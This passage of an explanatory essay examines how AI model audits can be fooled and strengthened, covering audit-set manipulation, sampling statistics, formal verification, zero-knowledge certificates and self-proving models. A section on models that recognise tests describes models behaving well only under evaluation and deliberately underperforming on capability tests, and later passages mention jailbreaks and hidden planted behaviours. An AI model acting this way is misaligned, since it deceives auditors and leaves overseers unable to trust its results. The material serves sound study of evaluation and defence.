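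Most of these experiments used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple comparisons, on six standard datasets covering subjects such as credit and employment. The audit sets usually contained 1,000 records. In one experiment, the developer played an insurer that saves money by denying claims. Its model denied about as many claims on the audit set as an honestly trained model would, but denied nearly all claims in fresh data.

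Tests of fairness failed in the same way. One common test measures the gap between the rates at which two groups get a positive decision. Luck and colleagues produced models with almost no gap between men and women on the audit set. On other data, nearly everyone of one sex got a positive decision and almost nobody of the other did.

The evidence for neural networks is weaker. On one employment dataset, a network averaged 88.8% on the audit set and 69.8% on other data, a much smaller difference than for decision trees. Luck and colleagues call their results for neural networks preliminary, and none of the experiments used a language model. But language models can memorise text, and a developer that has the test questions can train on them.

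The developer's proof was valid. It showed roughly that "the model behind this commitment scores at least 99% on these 1,000 records", which was true. Soundness only stops a prover from getting a false statement accepted, so it doesn't rule out this case. A program that stores the correct answers to those 1,000 records and answers "deny" to everything else would score 100%, and the lender could prove that score.

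The commitment also guaranteed that customers got the model that had passed, but the developer had no need to switch models because it wanted to use the one that passed.

A proof of training would not have helped either, because the developer ran an ordinary training algorithm correctly, on data of its own choosing. An auditor could also require the developer to prove that its training data statistically resembled the audit set. Luck and colleagues tried two standard tests for this, which compare the averages and the spread of two samples. Neither detected the attack in their experiments, and the manipulated data passed more often than honest data did.

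Luck and colleagues then examined nine published schemes for certifying models. Three were vulnerable, and three more would be if the auditor used a public dataset, as their designers suggest. The other three resisted the attack, but their proofs cover only the audit set or the questions that customers have already asked. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in the earlier papers is correct, but its guarantees were narrower than an auditor would want.

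One of the vulnerable schemes certifies differentially private training. Without seeing an audit set, the developer could weaken the privacy protection through its choice of training data and still prove that it had followed the training procedure exactly.

### Commit first, then draw the questions

For tests of accuracy and fairness, the protocol of Luck and colleagues prevents the lender from fitting its model to the test questions. The lender can train the model however it likes, but must commit to it before the auditor draws fresh questions at random from the population of interest. The auditor then sends the questions to the lender, which proves that the committed model meets the pass mark.

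The order affects whether the audit measures the model's error rate on the whole population. Suppose the model is fixed first and gets a share L of the population wrong. Each fresh question then has probability L of landing in that share, so the error rate on the audit set tends towards L as the auditor adds questions. If the lender picks the model after seeing the questions, the error rate on the audit set may be unrelated to L.

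Luck and colleagues turn this into a definition of a secure certificate, which adds a condition to the usual ones for commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. An honest developer with a good enough model must still nearly always pass. But a model that falls clearly short on the whole population must nearly always fail, whatever a dishonest developer does. The shortfall has to be clear because no finite sample can separate a model that is barely good enough from one that falls barely short.

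Suppose the regulator wants an error rate of at most t, and allows a margin of δ for chance. The lender passes if the error rate on n fresh questions is at most t + δ. Then a model with L ≤ t fails with probability at most

2e^(−2nδ²),

and a model with L > t + 2δ passes with probability at most the same amount. With 10,000 questions and a margin of two percentage points, that is 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.07%. If the regulator's target is 5%, the lender may get up to 7% of the questions wrong, and a pass is strong evidence that it gets no more than 9% of the population wrong. Halving the margin to one point would take 40,000 questions.

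The requirements are harder to meet for fairness. The uncertainty depends on how many people are sampled from the smaller group, and it is twice as wide because the auditor is comparing two rates. If 5% of a lender's customers belong to a minority group, the auditor would have to draw about 200,000 customers at random to get 10,000 from that group, or else sample the two groups separately.

One of the nine schemes, an early design by Kang and colleagues, already used the right order, in which the developer commits to its model before the client reveals the test questions. The client also commits to the test beforehand, and both put money into escrow. If the developer can't prove the accuracy it promised, it loses its deposit. Otherwise, the client pays for the service.

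Auditors need new questions for each audit, because the lender sees the questions during the audit and could train the next version of its model on them. In the experiments, knowing a small part of the audit set was enough for the attack to work. Luck and colleagues suggest that auditors keep collecting new data, use further cryptography to hide the questions, or audit continuously on real customers' questions. The trusted hardware of Schnabl and colleagues could also hide the questions. But their prototype uses public benchmarks, so a developer could have trained on the questions years earlier, and encrypting them on the day of the test wouldn't help.

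The lender can also improve its odds by trying repeatedly. Suppose a bad model has a 5% chance of passing. A lender that submits 20 different bad models, each with a fresh set of questions, has a 64% chance of passing at least once. It could then show the regulator only the certificate for a model that passed. The auditor should record every attempt in a transparency log, including the failures, and make the pass mark stricter as the number of attempts grows.

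### What 3,000 clean answers are worth

The margins above are fine for an exam mark but much too wide for serious errors. A regulator would not be satisfied with evidence that the assistant tells at most 9% of customers something dangerously wrong. For such errors, the auditor hopes to see no failures and, if there are none, can use the same formula as for catching substituted replies.

With a failure rate of p, the assistant passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

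p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This means that a model with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through.

At a failure rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 of the lender's 1,048,576 emails would be bad. At the same rate, a company that handles ten million requests a day could have 10,000 failures a day and still hold a valid certificate.

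| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Tests needed, with no failures | Failures at that rate, with ten million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 100,000 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 10 a day |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion | One every 100 days |

Most auditors could not run the three billion tests in the last row. That many tests would equal 300 days of that company's traffic, and at Sable's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, the proofs alone would cost about $190 million. Yet some failures, such as an agent wiping a bank's records, are serious enough to matter even at a rate of one in a billion. To rule those out, an auditor would need an argument that covers every input rather than a sample.

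A rule that allows no failures can also reject good models from honest developers. An assistant that fails one in 10,000 questions has a tenth of the failure rate the regulator allows, yet it has about a one in four chance of failing at least one of 3,000 questions. The auditor could allow one failure, but one failure in 3,000 questions only supports a limit of about 0.16%. To support a limit of 0.1% with one failure, the auditor would have to ask about 4,700 questions.

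The tests must also be independent. An auditor who writes 30 questions and has a language model rephrase each one 100 times has 3,000 prompts, but an assistant that answers one version of a question correctly will probably answer the others correctly too. The effective sample size may be closer to 30, in which case passing every test shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 10%.

### Questions the auditor didn't draw

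These limits apply to the population the auditor drew the questions from. Suppose that population was last year's emails, 1% of which were about missed payments. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 30 such questions. If the assistant answered all 30 properly, the auditor could conclude only that it fails on less than about 10% of questions about missed payments. It could do badly on that subject and still have an overall failure rate below 0.1%.

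A recession then raises the share of questions about missed payments from 1% to 5%. If no kind of question has become more than five times as common, the overall failure rate can be at most five times the old one, so the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. This limit doesn't cover new kinds of questions. If the lender introduces a mortgage and 2% of customers ask about it, the assistant might get every one of those answers wrong.

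An auditor can protect against the first problem by testing each important subject separately with 3,000 questions. For the second, the auditor needs recent questions from customers. In a scheme called OATH, one of the three that resisted the attack, the auditor receives commitments to customers' real questions and the model's decisions, and can check those decisions for fairness. However, the check happens only after customers have received their answers.

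Adversarial users are harder to sample. In the benchmark of toxic messages that Schnabl and colleagues used, 1.78% are jailbreak attempts, in which users try to get a model to ignore its restrictions. A sample of 500 would contain about nine. Even if a model refused all nine, it might still comply with as many as 28% of such attempts.

Adding more jailbreaks to the audit set would help, but an attacker doesn't pick at random from last year's attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. The auditor uses the same calculation, but the attacker can also learn from each failure and share what works. Bicakci draws a related contrast between the audits of Schnabl and colleagues, where the auditor chooses the inputs, and a working system that assesses grant applications, where the applicants write the inputs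 and have a strong incentive to look for a weakness.

### Mistakes in the grading

A certificate records the failures that the grading program detected. In Schnabl and colleagues' general-knowledge test, the rounded model sometimes gave replies that the program couldn't parse as answers. Counting those replies as wrong gave a score of 51.4%, while leaving them out gave 57.4%. Both rules are defensible, and the hardware would sign the score from either one.

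Grading matters more when a second language model does it. If the grader misses half of the assistant's misleading answers at random, then after 3,000 answers without a recorded failure, the upper limit on the true failure rate is 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If it misses nine in ten, the limit is 1%. These corrections are tolerable, but graders seldom make mistakes at random. If the grader makes the same error as the assistant, such as treating two missed payments as having no effect on a credit record, it will approve that answer every time, and asking more questions will not reveal the error.

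Graders also reject some good answers, so somebody has to review the rejected answers by hand. The reviewer should read some of the approved answers too, because any failures the grader missed will be among them. If a loan specialist reads 300 randomly chosen approved answers and finds nothing wrong, probably fewer than 1% of the approved answers are bad. That limit is much weaker than the 0.1% on the certificate, but it is based on an expert's judgement.

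### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave well because it can tell that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed their cars to do this, and a developer could train a language model to do the same. A commitment to the model's weights does not prevent this, because the same weights can produce one behaviour in tests and another in use.

A model can behave differently when tested even if its developer didn't intend it to. Schnabl and colleagues list models that deliberately underperform in evaluations among the problems facing auditors, and cite 2025 research that found language models can do this. In the Hugging Face incident, what some of OpenAI's agents had read about their test also affected their conduct, but made it worse.

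The effect on a certificate depends on how well the model can tell tests from real requests. Suppose it recognises a share a of the test questions, mistakes a share b of real requests for tests, and fails at a rate m, but only when it believes a request is real. The auditor sees a failure rate of (1 − a)m, and customers see (1 − b)m. If a is 90% and b is 10%, then 3,000 clean tests show that 0.1 × m is below 0.1%, so m could be as high as 1% and customers could see failures in 0.9% of their requests. With ten million requests a day, that would be 90,000 failures rather than the 10,000 implied by a 0.1% failure rate. If the model recognised 99% of the tests, customers could see failures in 9% of their requests, and if it recognised all of them, the clean result would set no limit on the failure rate customers see.

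One solution is to draw the test questions at random from real requests and keep the same standing instructions and formatting, so that nothing in them distinguishes a test from ordinary work. Then a equals b in the formula, and the 0.1% limit holds again, however suspicious the model is. The lender could do this for single questions by letting the auditor draw them from its recent emails, if its customers' privacy allowed.

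Tests of longer tasks are harder to disguise as real use. The auditor can replay a customer's first message, but the customer's second message would depend on the assistant's reply, so someone has to invent it. An assistant that can send emails or move money also needs simulated inboxes and bank accounts during the test, since the auditor can't let it make mistakes with real ones. Empty inboxes, invented addresses or balances that are all round numbers may reveal the simulation.

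For some tests, a low score counts as a pass. A regulator that wants evidence that a model can't break into computers might pass it only if it solves fewer than 5% of a set of hacking exercises. A model that recognised the exercises as a test could fail them deliberately. New exercises wouldn't expose this if the model recognised those as a test too, and the proof of its low score would still be valid.

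## Proofs about every possible input

Formal verification doesn't test the model, so the model has no test to recognize. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove from the weights that the network satisfies the property on every input in the set. The lender couldn't fit its model to the auditor's questions either, because a proof covers the whole set.

The claim "It never does X, on any input" needs a proof that covers every possible input. Such a proof can cover even an infinite set of inputs, as can be seen with a network small enough to check by hand.

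### A network with two hidden units

Suppose a network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂.

ReLU replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number alone. The property to prove is that y is never negative.

The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Therefore y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct, but they leave open whether y can be negative. y can equal −1 only if h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 at once, which is impossible because h₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and h₂ is 1 only when x₁ is 1. The method misses this conflict because it bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, even though both depend on the same inputs.

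A better method keeps the inputs in the formula. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, so h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. It follows that

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + 3x₂ − 1)/2,

which is never below −1/2. That is closer, but still not a proof.

Splitting the inputs into two cases completes the proof. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂. If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂. Neither value of y can be negative, so the property holds for every pair of inputs.

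### How the cases multiply

In the example, the verifier had to split only on the sign of x₁ − x₂. It did not need to split on h₁, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. If a network has n units whose sign is undecided, the verifier may have to consider 2ⁿ combinations. Ten units give 1,024 combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Verifiers avoid checking most of these combinations individually by using a method called branch and bound. They calculate bounds for the whole set of inputs and stop if those bounds prove the property. Otherwise, they split on one unit and calculate new bounds for each half. One good split may resolve thousands of combinations, but in bad cases the work still doubles with every unit.

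Deep networks also make the bounds looser. If each layer doubled the gap between the calculated range and the true one, 30 layers would widen it by a factor of about a billion, and the verifier would have to split the problem into far more cases to compensate.

How hard a network is to verify depends on how it computes its function as well as on the function itself. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that more of its units have an undecided sign, without changing any output. A developer could therefore make a model harder to verify without customers noticing.

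### What verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current tools do. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds like the one above with branch and bound, and runs on a GPU. It proved the property in 1,982 of the main track's 3,373 tasks and found a violating input in 1,182, leaving about 6% unsettled.

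The competition is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 16 main groups of tasks for 2025, and the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 groups. The 94% is not a success rate for networks in general, because the participants propose and vote on the tasks and choose their tools' settings.

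One long-standing group of tasks uses ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden units. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some proofs took days and others never finished. The competition now allows just under two minutes for each task.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. In some of its 18 tasks, only one pixel may change. The competition's vision transformers, which have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, are more relevant to the lender because language models are also transformers. The 32-billion-parameter model that Solberg used to test Sable is more than 400,000 times as large as any of them.

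Most of the image tasks concern local robustness. For a given image x₀ and a small number ε, the property is that

F(x) gives the same label as F(x₀) whenever no pixel of x differs from x₀ by more than ε.

For the vision transformers, ε is 1/255, which is one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. The proof covers an enormous number of images, all of which look like the same photograph to a person.

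Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but guarantees that cover larger changes to the input are harder to obtain. One of the competition's classifiers labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% were both correct and robust to changes of up to 2/255. The same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 labelled 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 35.5% were correct and robust to changes of that size.

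### From images to sentences

A language model's input is text, which has no obvious equivalent of changing each pixel slightly. The competition's safeNLP tasks therefore use a language model to convert each sentence into a point, given by a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units to classify it. One of the two classifiers recognises people asking whether they are talking to a robot. The researchers generated variants of each question, drew the smallest box that contained all their points, and used verifiers to try to prove that the network labels every point in the box correctly.

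The lender could use such a network to spot customers who ask about missed payments and pass them to a member of staff. The proof would cover the small classifier but not the language model that turns sentences into numbers. If a customer phrased her question in a way the researchers hadn't generated, it might fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to a complete language model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. It tests whether small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt could change the next token. For changes of up to 0.002, which are presumably too small to turn one word into another, it certified 40% of the 50 samples. The method relies on a safety multiplier of 2, which the researchers adopted because a smaller one had produced false certificates. They found no false certificates in 150 further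 checks on GPT-2, but even if those checks were independent, they would only show that the rate of false certificates is probably below about 2%.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the main verification methods so far work only on small networks, and predicts that recent progress will make individual properties provable for models with billions of parameters. That may happen, but a property such as "this synonym doesn't change the answer" would be much easier to prove than "no message makes the assistant mislead a customer about a fee".

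### Mistakes in the verifier and the arithmetic

Verifiers can have bugs, like any other program. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, yet NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. An unfinished tool called Agate gave 955 such answers. The organisers can check a result that a property fails by running the network on the counterexample, but they have no such simple check for a result that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a proof that a separate program can check.

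Even a correct verifier may prove something about the wrong model. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the lender's server rounds its sums and may add numbers in a different order each time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that an attacker can exploit this difference. For example, a hidden unit could compute a sum that is 1 in exact arithmetic but can become 0 through rounding, and the attacker can make the network misbehave when that happens. Using more precise arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help unless the server used it too. Serving an integer version of the model would remove the variation, but the verifier would also have to follow that version's rounding rules.

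### Shorter proofs from an explanation

Verifiers work through a network's cases without using any knowledge of what its parts do. Researchers who understood the parts might be able to skip most of the cases. Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using very small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list. They tried to prove a lower limit on how often each model is right across all possible lists.

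Lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 give about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all and measure the model's exact accuracy. Lists of 20 numbers give about 10³⁶, which is too many to try. But if researchers discover that the model gives the most attention to the largest number and then copies it, a program could check the attention for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of numbers and the copying for each of the 64 numbers. It could then combine the results into a guarantee for every list.

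*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program, V(θ, E), that takes the weights θ and an explanation E and returns a worst-case limit on the model's performance. Because the program checks the explanation against the weights, a wrong explanation produces a weak guarantee rather than a false one. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses this method to compare explanations of networks that learned to combine permutations, and argues that earlier explanations did not fully account for what those networks do.

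The main obstacle is whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 small, unexplained effects each shift the model's score by up to 0.01 in either direction. In practice they mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for all of them shifting the score the same way, by a total of 1. If the right answer leads by only 0.5, the proof fails even though the model may never make a mistake. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of the typical case, but these would not guarantee the model's behavior on every input.

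People have also had to write these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the key bottleneck for larger models, and explores using a crosscoder, a second network trained to break a model's internal numbers down into simpler features. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verifiers to help interpret a network, by finding a small part of it that provably agrees with the whole across a continuous region of inputs. The two approaches could complement each other if both improve, but neither is close to explaining the lender's assistant.

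### FairProof

A verifier needs the weights, and the lender wants to keep them private. But checking a finished certificate is an ordinary calculation, so the lender can commit to its weights and prove in zero knowledge that the certificate is correct.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) does this for networks that make decisions such as approving loans. A loan applicant might want to know whether being a foreign worker affected her application. Her certificate is a number, ε, which guarantees that anyone whose other details are within a distance ε of hers gets the same decision, whether or not they are a foreign worker.

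The lender calculates ε from the way a ReLU network divides up its inputs. In the example above, the line x₁ = x₂ cut the square of inputs into two regions, and y followed a single linear formula in each. Larger networks have many more regions, all with flat sides. The lender's program starts in the customer's region, crosses the nearest side into the next region, and keeps taking the nearest side it hasn't yet crossed until it reaches one where the decision changes. The distance to that side is the certificate for one value of the sensitive detail. The program repeats the search for every other value and keeps the smallest result.

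The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units, so proving something about all of them would take too long. The lender instead proves five facts about the regions it visited:

- The first region contains the customer's details.
- Each distance is correct.
- Each new region really is a neighbour of the last one.
- The final side is a place where the decision changes.
- The program took the sides in order of distance.

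The lender also proves that it kept the smallest result and that the committed network made the decision, so it can't use one network to decide the application and a fairer one to produce the certificate.

Yadav and colleagues save more work by measuring the distance to the whole plane containing a side, even if the side covers only part of it. In two dimensions, the distance from the point (0, 0) to the line 3u + 4v = 10 is 10/√(3² + 4²) = 2. If the side is a segment of that line that doesn't include the point closest to (0, 0), the true distance is greater than 2. The certified fairness near this customer can therefore be lower than the network's true fairness, but never higher.

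The networks had at most ten hidden units. On a standard set of German credit applications, the proof for each applicant took an average of 1.17 minutes and was 43.5 KB on average. The lender also has to calculate a point inside every region before serving anyone. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be impractical for very large models.

The certificate also depends on which details someone chose to treat as sensitive and how they chose to measure distance. If the network gives lower scores to everyone from certain neighbourhoods where most foreign workers live, a customer from one of them could still receive a valid certificate with a large ε, because the certificate compares her with people from similar neighbourhoods, who all get the same treatment.

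### Larger private certificates

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) proves robustness for networks of up to 2.9 million parameters, about 10,000 times the size of those in FairProof. Its system, PANDA, uses straight-line bounds instead of enumerating regions. The lender calculates the bounds privately and then proves only that they are valid.

For the line above ReLU in the first example, that takes two checks. The line (z + 1)/2 meets ReLU at z = −1 and z = 1, and because ReLU never curves downwards, the line must stay on or above it everywhere in between. Some networks use S-shaped functions instead of ReLU, and Zhong and colleagues show that checking four points is enough for those. The proof therefore covers infinitely many values of z with only a few comparisons.

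Proving the robustness of one image took about four minutes for the largest ReLU network, and checking the proof took about ten seconds. The ordinary verifier needed less than half a second. Zhong and colleagues timed a version without the zero-knowledge protection and expect the full version to take only a small constant factor longer. Their proof applies to an integer version of the network, and they rely on experiments as evidence that the result carries over to the original. PANDA can't certify every robust image because its bounds may be too loose, like the −1/2 in the example.

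*FairZK* (2025) proves a limit on a model's unfairness across a whole population, calculated from the model's weights and summary figures about the inputs. It scales to a model with 47 million parameters, for which the proof takes 343 seconds. Zhong and colleagues consider such limits weaker than guarantees for individual inputs. A lender might still prefer a population-wide limit, because a regulator is more likely to ask about its customers as a whole than about a single customer.

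### The case for provable safety

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only path to controlling AI that is more capable than people. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a short program can check it. People could therefore let a powerful AI search for the proof and rely on the result without trusting or understanding the AI.

Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It requires a model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides evidence that the AI meets the specification according to that model. They point out that society already holds critical infrastructure to high safety standards, and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. Above some level of risk, they would require developers to demonstrate safety rather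 than leave regulators to find the danger.

The verification competition includes tiny working examples of this. In one, cersyve, the network under test incorporates the control policy, the equations for how the system moves and the safety limits. The verifier has to prove that a safety certificate holds everywhere in a bounded set of states, each described by two to six numbers. This is a stronger guarantee than robustness around selected photographs, and it's possible because someone could write down both the equations of motion and the safety limits.

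### What the critics doubt

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such cases don't extend to the world at large. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a proof could start from. Even with the rules, the verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one kind of proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers are still discovering structures in the human gut whose function nobody knows.

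The problem arises even for a simple machine. Another of the competition's examples is a controller that keeps a drone stable, with a small neural network approximating the drone's real motion. A proof that the controller works therefore applies only to that approximation. Engineers can measure how far a real drone departs from it, but doing the same for the effect of an email on a worried borrower would be much harder.

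The specification is an even bigger problem for the lender. The drone's limits can be stated in terms of a few numbers, but whether the assistant ever harms a customer depends on what she already believes, what she can afford and what she does next. A narrow rule like the one about the annual percentage rate would cover little of that.

One reply from supporters of provable safety is that a model of the world doesn't have to predict everything. It can allow for a range of possibilities, as the interval method did, and the proof can cover them all. This works well when the range is narrow. If the model allows for every way a customer might react to an email, the verifier will probably find some reaction that leads to harm, and no useful assistant will pass.

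Developers could also write new software together with its proof, which is easier than verifying a finished network. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified tools, but says these tools are no substitute for work on AI safety and that relying on them instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. For example, a lender could verify the program that moves its customers' money but might still want a language model to talk to those customers.

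Recent results give the most support to the reply that AI will greatly reduce the work of producing proofs. Engineers rarely use formal methods today, as critics often note, mainly because they require so much expert labour. In the 2026 competition, a verifier called Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 tasks with no recorded wrong answers. Its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. This is good evidence that AI can reduce the labour of building verifiers, but it has less bearing on the other two objections, because the competition supplies every specification and its tasks require very little knowledge of the world.

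### What theory rules out

Opponents sometimes go further and say that the project is mathematically impossible. They usually have in mind Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program computes, such as never outputting the word "free". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

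The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible program, but people routinely prove such properties for particular programs. A fixed network with a limited input length and finite-precision numbers is also much simpler than a program in general. It always finishes and has a finite number of inputs, so trying them all would settle any property that a program can check for each output. For the lender's assistant, that would take far longer than the age of the universe, but the problem is still decidable in principle. An agent that can run forever with unlimited memory is closer to what the theorem covers.

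Alfonseca and colleagues used a related argument about computability in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, objects in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* to press reports that interpreted the paper as ruling out designing complex AI without unintended consequences. A developer can choose a design it knows how to verify and discard the rest, so it doesn't need a method that works for every AI.

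*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. It defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. The sentence "This system will never assert this sentence" illustrates why the three conflict. Asserting it would be a false claim, so a safe system never does. The sentence is therefore true, and a person who trusts the system can say so, but the system cannot. The result depends on the words "never" and "always" in the definitions, and the lender's assistant can do its job without answering every question a person could.

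The limits from complexity theory matter more in practice. Zhong and colleagues note that deciding local robustness is NP-hard, so a method that did it quickly for every network could also quickly solve a large family of difficult puzzles. One such puzzle is to decide whether any choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, with conditions like "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The verification competition includes tasks made from these puzzles.

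A network can encode a puzzle by using 1 for true and 0 for false. For the condition "a or c is true, or b is false", the unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. Adding the outputs of one such unit per condition gives a total of 0 only when all the conditions hold. Inputs between 0 and 1 could give a total of 0 even when the puzzle has no solution, so the property has to exclude them. It can do this by requiring ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) to be 0, and likewise for every other variable, because this expression is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Proving that no permitted input gives a total of 0 is then the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

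Most computer scientists believe that these puzzles have no fast general method, but nobody has proved it. Even if they are right, that limit concerns the worst cases, and α,β-CROWN's 1,982 proofs show that many useful cases are easier. Anyone with the model can check an input that breaks a rule by running it. A certificate, even a private one, has to prove that no such input exists, and for some networks that proof may be impossibly long even if the property is true.

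Deliberate concealment is even harder to deal with, because under standard cryptographic assumptions some planted behaviours escape every efficient test. A regulator could do as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest and refuse any model whose developer hasn't proved it safe. That would keep out a supplier that had hidden something in its model, but at present it would also keep out the honest lender, which can't produce such a proof for a large language model either.

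## Checking each answer instead of the model

A lender that can't prove anything about its whole assistant can still check each of its answers. The lender asks for evidence with each answer and discards any answer whose evidence fails the check. The lender then has to trust only the checker, which can be a short program that people have examined closely.

Suppose someone asks a model for the greatest common divisor (GCD) of 1,071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The model answers 21 and supplies two more numbers, −3 and 7, as evidence. The checker first divides 1,071 and 462 by 21, gets 51 and 22 with no remainder, and so knows that 21 is a common divisor. It then calculates

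−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left side, so it divides 21 and can't be larger than 21. The answer is therefore right. An answer of 7 would have passed the division test but failed the other one, whatever evidence the model gave, because every sum of this form is a multiple of 21.

This argument doesn't depend on the model, so 21 would still be the right answer if the three numbers had come from a lucky guess or a poisoned network.

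### Checking a theorem

Lean, the language that Anthropic's researchers used to check FlashProve's protocol, does the same for theorems and programs. As *zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) describes, Lean translates the theorem into a type, which is a description of a kind of object, and the proof into an object. A small program called the kernel then checks that the object has the right type.

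A proof of "P and Q" is a pair (p, q), where p proves P and q proves Q. To prove the theorem "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true", the model has to supply a function that turns any such pair into a proof of "Q and P", such as the one that returns (q, p). The kernel checks that the first item returned proves Q and the second proves P. If the model submitted a function that returned (p, q) unchanged, the kernel would reject it, because the first item would prove P instead of Q. A long proof is a tree of small steps like these.

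The kernel is sound if it accepts proofs only of true theorems. That condition covers every possible submission, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an untrustworthy model wrote the proof. A model that usually fails can still be useful. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a training method that raised a model's success rate on one set of theorems from 32% to 48%. The model failed to prove the other 52%, but the kernel accepted no false theorems from it.

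Laufer and colleagues also prove that a program correctly removes duplicates from a list, which the lender might want to do before its staff call customers. They prove that the new list contains no duplicates, that it contains everything in the old list, and that it contains nothing else. If the lender had required only the first of these, a program that always returned an empty list would have passed.

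### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training models to supply such evidence themselves. In their scheme, the model receives a question x and gives an answer y. A verifier V, which people have written by hand and analysed, then asks the model a fixed number of follow-up questions before it accepts or rejects y. V must be complete, so that some honest prover can always convince it of the right answer. It must also be sound: for every question x, every wrong answer y and every possible prover,

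Pr[V accepts y] ≤ s,

where s is a small number called the soundness error.

The model has a separate score, its Verifiability, which is the probability that it answers a question drawn at random from some population and convinces V. A model with a Verifiability of at least β is "β-self-proving", and it must answer such questions correctly with probability at least β − s.

Suppose β is 96%. Out of 1,000 typical questions, V will accept about 960 of the model's answers. Some of the other 40 may be right but have a faulty proof. If users start asking a different kind of question, the number accepted could fall to zero, because Verifiability is an average over one population of questions. Soundness holds for each question separately, so an adversary who chooses the questions can make the model useless but can't raise the chance that V accepts a wrong answer above s. Testing the model on an audit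 set doesn't limit the chance of a wrong answer on questions an adversary chooses.

As with proofs of inference, a dishonest prover could keep trying until a wrong answer passes, so s has to be very small. If s is 1%, the verifier can run the check five times with fresh random choices and accept only if all five succeed, which cuts the chance of accepting a wrong answer to one in ten billion.

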